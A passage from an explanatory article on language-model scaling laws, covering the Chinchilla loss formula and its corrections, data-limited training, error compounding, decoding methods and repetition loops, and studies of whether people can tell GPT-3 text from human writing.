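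The two groups also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the vocabulary parameters, which make up almost a third of the smallest GPT-2 but only about 5 percent of the largest. From the smallest to the largest GPT-2, the parameter count grows 13-fold with them and 17-fold without them. Leaving them out makes model size seem to grow faster with compute, which raises the exponent, most of all among very small models.

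### Working the formula

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. It comes from comparing three predictors. An ideal one that knew the true probability of every continuation would have a loss of E. The best possible Transformer with N parameters does somewhat worse, because it can't represent every pattern in language, and A/N^α is the difference. The Transformer that training actually produces is worse again, since it has seen only D tokens, and B/D^β is that further difference. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

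For 1 billion parameters, N^0.34 is about 1,148, so the parameter term is 406.4 divided by 1,148, or 0.354. For 20 billion tokens, D^0.28 is about 766, which makes the data term 0.536. Adding both terms to 1.69 gives a loss of 2.58. The table repeats the calculation for Gopher and Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | E | Size term | Data term | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
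| Small example | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.69 | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.58 | 13.2 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 | 7.3 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 6.9 |

E is the largest term in every row. Most of the loss that scale can remove comes from limited data, and Gopher's data term is almost five times its size term. An infinitely large model trained on the same text as Gopher would have lowered the loss by only 0.052. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raised its loss by 0.031, while its additional training text lowered it by 0.088.

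The formula also gives the best split of a compute budget between model size and data. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter, so total compute is about 6ND. For a fixed budget, a model with 1 percent more parameters must therefore train on about 1 percent fewer tokens. That change lowers the size term by about α percent and raises the data term by about β percent. The split is best when these effects cancel, which happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. The best N therefore grows as compute to the power β/(α + β). If the two exponents are equal, this power is one half, which gives the rule that size and data should grow in proportion.

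### The floor and the rising price

E is the loss that remains no matter how much the model and training data grow, because even a perfect predictor can't always know the next word. After "She opened the letter from her", the next word could be "mother", "bank", "landlord" or many others. An E of 1.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 5.4 for an ideal predictor. The value depends on the kind of text and on how the text is divided into tokens. Nobody has measured it directly; it comes from extending the fitted curve to infinite model size and data.

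The rest of the loss can be reduced, but each further reduction takes a larger increase in parameters or text. A model with 1 billion parameters needs 2.7 times as many to lower the size term by 0.1. Lowering it by another 0.1 takes a further 4.4 times as many, and the next 0.1 takes 22 times as many again, which brings the model to about 250 billion parameters. Adding more parameters beyond that can lower the size term by at most another 0.054. The data term also falls slowly, and halving it takes nearly 12 times as much text.

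Increasing model size and training data together also brings diminishing returns. Chinchilla has 70 times the parameters of the small example and was trained on 70 times the tokens, so it took 4,900 times the compute, and its loss is 0.64 lower. Multiplying compute by 4,900 again would lower the loss by only another 0.18.

A small change in loss may still matter a lot. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that once the loss is close to the floor, its distance from the floor is a more meaningful measure than the loss itself. By the formula, Chinchilla's loss is less than 3 percent below Gopher's, but its distance from the floor is 19 percent smaller.

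### Correcting the constants

Solving the published formula exactly gives about 70 tokens per parameter, rather than the rule's 20. For Chinchilla, α times the size term is 0.028 and β times the data term is 0.046. Since these should be equal, the formula implies that Chinchilla was too large and was trained on too little text.

Hoffmann and colleagues had not released their data, but one of their graphs showed each model as a dot coloured by its loss. For *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI extracted the dots' positions and colours from the graph file and recovered 240 usable results. Fitting the same formula to these results gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

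Part of the difference was due to rounding. The original value of β was 0.2849, and rounding it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical training set. The rest came from the fitting program, which averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The resulting numbers were so small that the program stopped before finding the best constants. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains some implausibly narrow error margins, which would have required around 600,000 training runs.

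| Constants | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 2.58 (perplexity 13.2) | 1.94 (6.9) | 1.69 (5.4) |
| Published, unrounded | 2.53 (12.6) | 1.92 (6.8) | 1.69 (5.4) |
| Re-estimated | 2.53 (12.6) | 1.97 (7.2) | 1.82 (6.2) |

The choice of constants has little effect on the predicted loss within the range of the experiments. It has more effect on the floor and on how the remaining loss is divided between model size and data. With the new constants, Chinchilla's size and data terms are almost equal, at 0.081 and 0.075, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, as it was with the two methods that didn't rely on the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the Chinchilla paper's practical guidance.

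The best ratio of training tokens to parameters remains quite uncertain for the largest models. At 10^26 operations, about 170 times Chinchilla's compute, Besiroglu and colleagues could not rule out any ratio between 4 and 40. Researchers are also still revising the formula for prediction error. The version in *Skaling* (2026) keeps Chinchilla's separate exponents but makes the effects of size and data depend on each other, as Kaplan's equations do. In one test, its error on the most distant predictions was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, though in another the two were nearly equal.

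The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of 20 minimises loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects many users may therefore choose to train a smaller model on far more text than the rule suggests.

### When the text runs out

Chinchilla's formula assumes that every training token is new. But good text is scarce compared with the compute now available, so developers often train for several epochs, or full passes through the same data.

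In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on up to 900 billion tokens. They found that training on the same text for up to four epochs gave almost the same loss as training on an equal amount of new text. To model the effect of repetition, they replaced D in the formula with an amount of "effective data", U × (1 + k(1 − e^(−R/k))), where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and k is a fitted constant. The first repetitions count almost as much as new text, but later ones add less and less, and the total can never exceed U × (1 + k).

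In this formula repetition can become useless but never harmful, although in practice it can make a model overfit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and added an overfitting penalty to Chinchilla's formula (*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, 2026). In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of repetitions and N/U is the number of parameters per unique token. The penalty grows with N/U because a large model memorises a small dataset more easily.

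They then tested the competing formulas by training a model with the size and number of epochs that each one gave for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. Chinchilla's formula gave 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and the model reached a perplexity of 20.4. The effective-data approach gave 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, with a perplexity of 19.3. The most elaborate version of the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs, with a perplexity of 17.7. When text is scarce, extra compute can therefore help more if it is used to train a larger model than if it is used to repeat the text more times.

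How many times training data can usefully be repeated depends on how the model is trained. Weight decay, a common technique, discourages memorisation by continually pulling parameters towards zero. When Lovelace and colleagues made it ten times stronger than usual, the overfitting penalty fell by about 70 percent. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues at Q Labs, 2026) describes a law that adds two terms to Chinchilla's three: an overfitting penalty, and a gain from averaging the predictions of several models or of several saved stages of one training run. Its training method strengthens weight decay as the model and the number of epochs grow. With this method, larger models and more epochs keep lowering the loss on a fixed dataset, whereas with earlier methods they eventually raised it.

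For 5 trillion tokens and 10^29 operations, the law from Vegesna and colleagues calls for about 7,000 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, or more than a quadrillion across all the models being averaged. This is a very long extrapolation, since the compute budget is about 170,000 times Chinchilla's and they report checking their training settings at 16 times the compute used to fit them. The experiments are better evidence that Chinchilla's rule fails when text is scarce than for any particular number of parameters at that scale.

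### Ladders of small models

A laboratory can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it tests design choices on small ones. *MAI-Thinking-1*, a 2026 technical report from Microsoft AI, describes this procedure in detail. The company's base model has almost a trillion parameters, but only about 35 billion are active (used) for any one token. Before training it on 30 trillion tokens, the company built a "ladder" of models with the same proportions, starting at 365 million active parameters, and trained each on the same number of tokens per active parameter.

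The developers fitted L = AC^(−α) + E to the ladder, where L is the loss and C is the training compute, measured in either operations or training time. To evaluate a proposed change, they trained the altered model and used the curve to calculate how much compute the old design would have needed to reach the same loss. Dividing that by the compute the altered model used gives the efficiency gain, so a gain of 1.3 means that the old design would have needed 30 percent more. They repeated the test on several rungs because many improvements shrink as models grow. The gain also depends on how compute is measured. One alternative layout had a gain of 1.03 when they counted operations but only 0.82 when they counted training time, because it ran less efficiently on their hardware.

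A fitted scaling law holds only for the training recipe that produced it, because improvements to the model design or the data shift the whole curve. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. A law fitted to the older recipe would have overestimated the compute needed for that result by a factor of about fifty.

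Tests on small models can also mislead developers about which data will work best for a large one. For an earlier generation of models, Microsoft AI compared a training mix rich in science and mathematics with one that was about half computer code. With 5 billion active parameters, the science mix gave the lower loss on held-out scientific text, as expected. With 23 billion, it led early in training, but the code mix overtook it about halfway through the 20 trillion tokens. The developers suspect the cause was two scientific sources with many near-duplicates, which made up 11.8 percent of the science mix but only 0.3 percent of the code mix. A small model could still learn from these sources, while a large one had probably already learned all it could from them. Microsoft AI has since compared data mixes at several scales and limited any dataset to eight passes when choosing the mix.

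### What a forecast of the loss leaves out

A scaling law predicts only the loss, not how good generated text will be or whether a model will succeed at a given task. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would bring better results on language tasks, and noted that abilities might change abruptly even while the loss falls smoothly.

Models with lower loss usually get better results, but not on every task. Chinchilla beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments with 500 million unique tokens, models built using the effective-data formula had lower perplexity than those built using Chinchilla's, but were slightly worse on average at predicting the text of 19 language-understanding tasks.

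Microsoft AI guides its early training decisions by loss, measured on nearly 40 private collections of text, with code given half the weight. Loss takes little computation to measure, and it is less sensitive than test scores to incidental details of format, such as whether a model has learned how multiple-choice questions work. Choosing the collections and their weights is a judgement about what the model is for, which scaling laws do not determine. The company calls finding the measurements that best predict a model's later performance "a fundamental open challenge".

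## Why does lower prediction error make generated text more coherent?

The loss measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote, while coherence is a property of text that the model writes. The two are connected because a program that generates text draws from the same probabilities that the loss measures. In the lighthouse story, Marta's brother has drowned. A model that uses only the last few words will give a fairly high probability to his complaining about the trams. A model that also uses the first sentence will give it a much lower probability. Dead characters seldom speak in real stories, so the second model will have a lower loss on those stories and will also seldom generate text in which a dead character speaks.

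A model with the lowest possible loss would write text statistically identical to human text. Above that minimum, a lower loss doesn't guarantee more coherence, since the improvement could come from better spelling. Whether coherence improves depends on which words the model has learned to predict.

### From common phrases to distant facts

Chang and Bergen describe how a model's predictions early in training resemble those of a table of word frequencies, and then those of a table of adjacent word pairs. Models trained to fill in blanks learn the rules of grammar within roughly the first fifth of training. Kaplan and colleagues found that models trained to predict the next token also learn short-range patterns before longer-range ones. Nearly every sentence contains examples of grammar, while few words depend on text several sentences earlier.

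Keeping track of people and objects is harder. After "I doubt Michael baked a cake", some models continue as if the cake existed. Chang and Bergen report that larger models are better at recognising whether a phrase introduces a new object or only mentions a possible one.

A small change in loss can accompany a large change in coherence. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement by Fang and colleagues that only about 9 percent of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. Perplexity on those tokens correlated strongly with models' results on other tasks (−0.96), while perplexity on the rest hardly correlated with them. If a model doubled the probability it gave to the correct token in that 9 percent and improved nowhere else, its average loss would fall by only 0.06.

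Malkin, Wang and Jojic (2021), in *Coherence boosting*, showed how weakly older models used distant words. In one example, a speaker introduces herself as Natasha and is soon asked for her name again. Given the whole conversation, a dialogue model assigned a probability of 1.9 percent to "Alex" and 1.7 percent to "Natasha". Given only the end of the conversation, it assigned 0.0042 percent to "Natasha". The introduction made "Natasha" about 400 times more likely, but still less likely than "Alex".

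Their correction favours words that the longer context makes more likely. It raises each word's full-context probability to the power 1.5, divides by the square root of its short-context probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. This raised the probability of "Natasha" to 20.5 percent, well ahead of "Alex". On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word when that word depends on the whole passage, the best exponent for the short-context probability was −0.6 for the smallest GPT-2 and −0.2 for the largest GPT-3. Larger models needed less correction because they already made better use of distant words.

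### A rough test on GPT-2

If this account is right, larger models should gain most where distant words matter most. Radford and colleagues' GPT-2 results on LAMBADA, WikiText-103 and One Billion Word fit this prediction, but results on two of their other datasets make the pattern less clear. The table shows the fall in log-perplexity, or loss per word, from the smallest model to the largest.

| Dataset | Text | Fall in log-perplexity |
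|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last words that depend on a whole passage | 1.40 |
| WikiText-103 | Whole Wikipedia articles | 0.76 |
| Penn Treebank | Newspaper text | 0.61 |
| One Billion Word | Shuffled single sentences | 0.58 |
| WikiText-2 | The same test articles as WikiText-103, with a smaller vocabulary | 0.47 |

The last row suggests that the way a dataset is prepared can affect the gain as much as whether its sentences are in order. WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have the same test articles, yet their gains differ by 0.29, which is more than the difference between WikiText-103 and the shuffled sentences.

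The comparison between LAMBADA and the other datasets is suggestive at best. The gain on LAMBADA is larger by too wide a margin to dismiss, but the test scores only one deliberately difficult word per passage, while the other datasets average over easy words too, so a larger model had more room to improve on LAMBADA.

### Loss by position

Kaplan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing models of different sizes on the same text. They recorded the loss at each position in stretches of 1,024 tokens. Later tokens have more text before them, and the loss fell with position approximately as a power law. Larger models had lower loss at every position except the first, where there is no context. This is good evidence that size helps a model mainly by letting it make better use of the preceding text.

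Larger models also improved faster over the first few tokens, so their advantage isn't confined to distant text. Kaplan and colleagues trained some modest-sized models on stretches of only 8 tokens, and these beat their largest model trained on 1,024-token stretches at predicting very early tokens. Even that large model evidently had more short-range patterns to learn, so the gains from size are partly in wording and partly in coherence.

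The fall in loss at later positions in a text reflects the order in the data. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found a similar curve for frames of video but not for the pixels of an image, where the loss was highest for the first pixels and near the centre. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) builds a theory on the assumption that uncertainty about the next token falls as a power law as the context grows. It splits the loss into the gains from each additional token of context. In this theory, a model improves by learning to use longer and longer stretches of text.

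### How mistakes compound

In training, a model always continues text that people wrote, but when it generates, it continues its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A 2023 forum post, *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, quotes an example from chess. Suppose ChatGPT writes that a queen was captured when it is still on the board. Chess books don't contain such mistakes, so the model has learned little about how to continue after one, and it chooses its next moves as if the queen were gone.

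The simplest calculation assumes that every token has the same chance e of introducing an error that makes the text incoherent, that these errors are independent, and that a text never recovers from one. The share of texts still coherent after n tokens is then (1 − e)^n.

| Chance of a slip per token | Survive 200 tokens | Survive 1,000 tokens | Length at which half survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 0.004% | 69 tokens |
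| 0.5% | 37% | 0.7% | 138 tokens |
| 0.1% | 82% | 37% | 693 tokens |

A modest improvement per token can therefore make generated text much more coherent. If a model goes from 99 to 99.9 percent sound tokens, the share of sound tokens rises by less than one percentage point, but 200-token samples that are sound throughout go from rare to typical.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the same calculation to argue that autoregressive models, which write one token at a time from their own output, are fundamentally flawed. In March 2024 he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that errors accumulate exponentially with the length of an answer, though he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". He thought further training could cover perhaps 80 percent of the questions people ask, but never the rest, which are enormously varied. He favoured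 systems that would plan an answer before putting it into words.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that the slip rate is constant and that slips are independent and irreversible. The formula also sets no fixed limit on how long text can stay coherent, because the slip rate e can fall. At one slip per million tokens, half of all texts would reach about 690,000 tokens without a slip.

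Arbuzov and colleagues reject a constant error rate. In their model, only k "key" tokens, such as facts and references to earlier characters, carry much risk of error, and the rest become safer as context builds up. Concentrating errors in this way doesn't by itself make long texts more likely to be error-free. At an error rate of 1 percent, a 200-token text has an average of two errors. If all of them fall on 18 key tokens, 9 percent of the total, the rate there is 11 percent and only 12 percent of texts are error-free, slightly fewer than with a constant rate. Arbuzov and colleagues are more optimistic about long texts because they also assume that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. They present this as a hypothesis and haven't fitted it to data.

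Dropping the assumption that errors are independent makes more difference. If errors come in clusters of ten instead of singly, the same average of two per text leaves about 82 percent of texts error-free. But dependence can also make text worse if one error makes the next more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches such a model, also without fitting it to data, in which the failure rate grows at every step.

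The strongest reply is that models can recover from errors. In the 2023 forum discussion, the writer Gwern pointed out that models reasoning in writing sometimes state a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as a text gets longer. Miranda suggests treating a text as either on course or off course. If each token has a 1 percent chance of knocking an on-course text off course and a 10 percent chance of bringing an off-course text back, the probability of being on course settles at about 91 percent, however long the text runs.

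This largely answers LeCun for a calculation or a proof, because only the corrected result counts. But in a story, once Marta's drowned brother has eaten breakfast, the sentences that follow can be sensible without removing the contradiction.

Experiments confirm that errors accumulate. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that generated text contains more error than the sum of the errors at individual steps, and that perplexity doesn't capture the excess. Text in which less error accumulated was more coherent, more varied and less repetitive. Compounding explains only part of the trouble with long sequences. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that the two smaller GPT-2 models misjudged the probabilities of long sentences by more than their average error per token would predict.

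LeCun was right that models condition on their own mistakes, but the exponential formula poorly predicted what models could write. Arbuzov and colleagues note that by 2025, models were producing coherent texts of several pages and routinely correcting themselves as they wrote.

### Why the likeliest text repeats itself

How often a text goes wrong also depends on how each token is chosen. Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tested this method with the 774M GPT-2 on 5,000 openings from web pages, generating up to 200 tokens for each. About 74 percent of the texts ended in a loop, which they defined as a phrase repeated at least three times at the end, compared with 0.28 percent of human texts.

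Holtzman and colleagues found that each time a phrase was repeated, the model assigned a higher probability to repeating it again. This held for nearly every phrase they tried, even random ones. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it can't break out of such a loop.

Searching harder for probable text doesn't make it more coherent. Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones. With 32 candidates, it continued GPT-2's unicorn story by repeating the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more, it ended the story without adding anything, for both the 774M and the 1.5B model.

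The most probable text isn't typical. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but even that sequence is very unlikely to occur. People similarly mix predictable words with surprising ones. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

Researchers still disagree about why models are so prone to loops. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) sets out two explanations. The first is repetition in the training text. Li and colleagues found evidence for this in 2023 by training GPT-2 models on more and less repetitive text. The second is circuits inside the network that copy earlier passages. The two may be connected, because the training text affects which circuits form.

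### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Drawing tokens in exact proportion to their probabilities, called pure sampling, avoids loops but sometimes picks unsuitable tokens. At any given point, tens of thousands of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are unsuitable. Each has a tiny probability, but if these add up to 2 percent at each step, a 200-token text has less than a 2 percent chance of avoiding them all. Pure sampling continued the unicorn story with the quotation "Lunch, marge."

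Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. Choosing k is difficult because the number of sensible next words varies. After "She poured the tea into her", a model might give "cup" 80 percent and "mug" 12 percent, and little else makes sense. After "She opened the letter from her", dozens of words would fit. A k of 40 allows nonsense in the first sentence, while a k of 2 makes the second monotonous.

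Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of tokens varies. With p at 0.9, "cup" and "mug" are enough for the tea, and rescaling gives them 87 and 13 percent. For the letter, the set includes as many words as it takes to reach 90 percent.

A third setting, temperature, divides the model's scores before they become probabilities. Karpathy's untrained "hello" model gave the letter o a probability of 84 percent. A temperature of 0.5 would raise that to 98 percent. Lower temperatures make unlikely tokens rarer but don't exclude them.

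In the results below, perplexity measures how predictable the generated text was to GPT-2 itself. Holtzman and colleagues wanted it to be close to that of human-written text, not as low as possible. The last column is HUSE, a score (higher is better) that combines readers' ratings of how typical a text seems with the text's probability under the model.

| Method | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop | HUSE |
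|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Nucleus sampling scored highest on HUSE, but top-k with a large k was close behind. HUSE penalises methods that rule out tokens completely, so Holtzman and colleagues blended some of the original probabilities back in when testing these two, and both scores depend on that adjustment. Nucleus sampling also didn't make the model consistent. In one sample, a report about stranded whales turned into one about birds.

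In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later explained why cutting off unlikely tokens works. They proved that a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could really occur. But a threshold may also remove rare words that a good writer would have used.

The sampling method affects coherence over longer distances too. Whitammer and colleagues counted tokens that were likely under the 774M GPT-2 given the full context but unlikely given only the last 20 tokens. Such tokens made up 4.03 percent of human text, 3.62 percent of text from nucleus sampling and 3.28 percent of text from pure sampling. Odd words probably make later words less likely to follow from the earlier text.

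### Comparing models of different sizes

Comparing two models' writing also means comparing their sampling methods, because a large model with greedy decoding can produce worse text than a small one with nucleus sampling. In tests on LAMBADA by Whitammer and colleagues, the smallest GPT-2 with their correction beat an uncorrected GPT-3 model about 20 times its size.

A fair comparison requires the same sampling settings for every model, but that may not be enough, because the measured effect of size can depend on the settings. In OpenAI's detection tests, the gap between the smallest and the largest GPT-2 was much narrower under top-k sampling than under pure sampling. Testing each model under several settings and also reporting the held-out loss is safer.

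### Repetition in 2025 and 2026

Holtzman and colleagues thought that larger models alone were unlikely to solve the problem, because training would still favour predictable words. But Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that loops became less severe as models grew and post-training data improved. Loops returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

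Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest and counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 percent of its responses, and a related model with 32 billion parameters looped in 37 percent. Higher temperatures removed most loops, but smaller models still wrote longer answers than larger ones.

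They trace some loops to steps that are hard to learn. Suppose the training text makes progress 70 percent of the time and returns to an earlier step 30 percent of the time. A model that can't tell which of five next steps is right will split the 70 percent among them, giving each 14 percent. Returning to an earlier step is then the most likely single choice, so greedy decoding picks it repeatedly.

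Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, found no significant link between model size and looping on 700 tasks designed to provoke it, such as long division and logic puzzles. In the Qwen3 family, loops of repeated statements fell from 10.4 to 4.3 percent of responses between the 8 and 32 billion parameter models, while loops of repeated digits rose from 18.9 to 26.4 percent. Size seems to help with verbal loops, the kind Pipis and colleagues describe, but not with numerical ones, which may explain why the two studies differ.

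Leading commercial models of 2025 did much better. With extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.1 looped on 4.7 percent of these tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 5.3 percent, and neither looped on two ordinary benchmarks. Repetition remains a problem in some systems. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that 46 percent of answers from a modified 27-billion-parameter model repeated a string of eight tokens, although only 4 to 6 percent contained loops or whole repeated sentences.

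Repetition loops often start from very few tokens. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) tested a model that looped in 26.6 percent of its outputs with greedy decoding and 5.9 percent with sampling. Replacing two tokens where the repetition began cut these rates to 10.8 and 0.7 percent.

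## Can readers tell the text of larger models from human writing?

Readers easily notice when a text is stuck in a loop, but subtler faults are harder to spot. By 2020, ordinary readers did little better than chance when asked to tell short machine-written news articles from human ones. Some readers could still recognise machine writing reliably in 2025, but mostly by its style rather than by a lack of coherence.

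### The GPT-3 news experiment

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It trained each on 300 billion tokens of text, so the differences among them come mostly from size. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether people could distinguish the models' news articles from real ones. The Cornell survey of GPT-2 had included no real articles for comparison.

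The researchers gave each model the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from newser.com and had it write an article for each. GPT-3 often treated the opening of a news story as a tweet and wrote replies to it, so the prompt included three earlier news articles as examples. Each model wrote five versions of each article, and a program chose the one closest in length to the original so that no one could pick the best. The articles averaged about 200 words.

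For each model, about 80 people in the United States took a quiz of 25 articles, half of them real. They rated each article on a five-step scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know". Another group took the quiz with deliberately bad machine articles, to check that participants were paying attention.

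| Model | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad control | 86% | 83–90% | 3.6% |
| 125 million | 76% | 72–80% | 4.9% |
| 350 million | 61% | 58–65% | 6.0% |
| 760 million | 68% | 64–72% | 8.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 62% | 59–65% | 7.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% | 7.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% | 6.2% |
| 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% | 7.8% |

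People spent more time per article as the models grew, so the fall in accuracy wasn't due to less effort.

The most convincing article by the largest model was about a split in the United Methodist Church, and only 12 percent of answers identified it as machine-written. The article wrongly says that a tenth of the church's members left in 1968 to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church, which actually merged with the Methodists that year. The easiest article to identify was about the actor Joaquin Phoenix and his tuxedo. A television presenter in the article tells him three times in a row that he can change his mind, yet only 61 percent of answers were correct.

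### An uneven decline

Accuracy was 24 points lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and the two confidence intervals are far apart, which is good evidence that size made the articles harder to detect. But accuracy didn't fall at every step. It rose from 61 to 68 percent between 350 and 760 million parameters, and at 6.7 billion it was still 60 percent. Nearly all of the decline came between the two smallest models and above 6.7 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues fitted a smooth power law to the eight results, which hides this pattern.

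The intervals for the 350 million and 760 million parameter models barely overlap, so luck in the choice of participants probably doesn't explain the whole reversal. However, the intervals reflect only the variation among people. Everyone judged articles on the same 25 stories, and each model wrote only one article per story, so a few unusually good or bad articles could have shifted a whole group's score. The 760 million group also lost 24 of its 81 members for failing a screening question, while the other groups lost 5 to 14 each. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the smaller model wrote better.

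The control's 86 percent shouldn't count as part of the effect of size. The control model was about as big as the smallest GPT-3 model, which has 125 million parameters, but it wrote without any context and with more random sampling. Those two differences explain why people detected its articles 10 points more often. The comparison between the smallest and largest models establishes that size matters, but Brown and colleagues' tiny p-values don't, because their significance tests compare each model with the control.

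A second test used 12 world news articles from Reuters, averaging 569 words, and GPT-3 versions averaging 498 words. The researchers showed each article in three stages and added comprehension questions to encourage careful reading. Accuracy was again 52 percent for the largest model, with a confidence interval of 48 to 57 percent, and 88 percent for the control. Earlier work had found that people detect machine text more easily when they see more of it, but accuracy here was no higher with the extra 300 words. The test included only the largest model and the control, so it can't show how size affects longer articles.

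### Can training help?

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with stories, local news and recipes. They cut each text off at the end of a sentence soon after 100 words. They recruited 780 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant rated five texts, some written by people and some by either the largest GPT-2 or the largest GPT-3.

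| Type of text | Accuracy with GPT-2 (1.5 billion) | Accuracy with GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 62% | 48% |
| News | 57% | 51% |
| Recipes | 55% | 50% |
| All | 57.9% | 49.9% |

GPT-3 was also trained on much more text than GPT-2, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. The difference was largest for stories, where the writer has the most freedom. Participants called about two thirds of the texts in the GPT-3 groups human, although only half were. They were about equally confident with both models, choosing "definitely" for roughly half of their answers.

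Participants' explanations suggest why they did so badly. In a sample of 150, nearly half of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only a quarter concerned what the text said. Grammar is a poor clue because models learn it early in training, as Chang and Bergen report. Participants also took spelling mistakes and a formal tone as signs of a person in some cases and of a machine in others. One attributed a GPT-3 text to a person, sure that a machine could not have written about a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son.

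Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on new participants. Accuracy rose to 52 percent with written advice to look for repetition and factual errors, 53 percent with comparisons of paired human and machine texts, and 55 percent with practice on three examples with explained answers. Only the practice examples improved accuracy significantly over no training, and the gain was not significant within any single type of text. The practice examples also raised the share of participants' reasons that concerned content from 25 to 50 percent. Participants were then paying more attention to content, which is a more useful guide, but 100 words may not have contained many clues for them to find.

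### Errors that remained

Readers who can't identify a text's author may still find errors in it. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, asked people to mark specific errors instead. Their method, Scarecrow, has ten categories, including self-contradiction, repetition, and statements that a reader would have to look up. Ten workers who had passed a paid training course marked each paragraph. The paragraphs continued the first sentence of a news article for 80 to 145 tokens. They came from the smallest and largest GPT-2, the largest GPT-3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on news, and journalists.

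Factual errors, violations of common sense and incoherence all declined up to GPT-3. Mistakes in grammar and usage, bad arithmetic, and departures from the topic of the prompt stopped declining before GPT-3. The result for grammar depends partly on how errors are measured. Dou and colleagues measured how much of the text the errors covered, but when they counted errors instead, grammar improved more clearly with model size.

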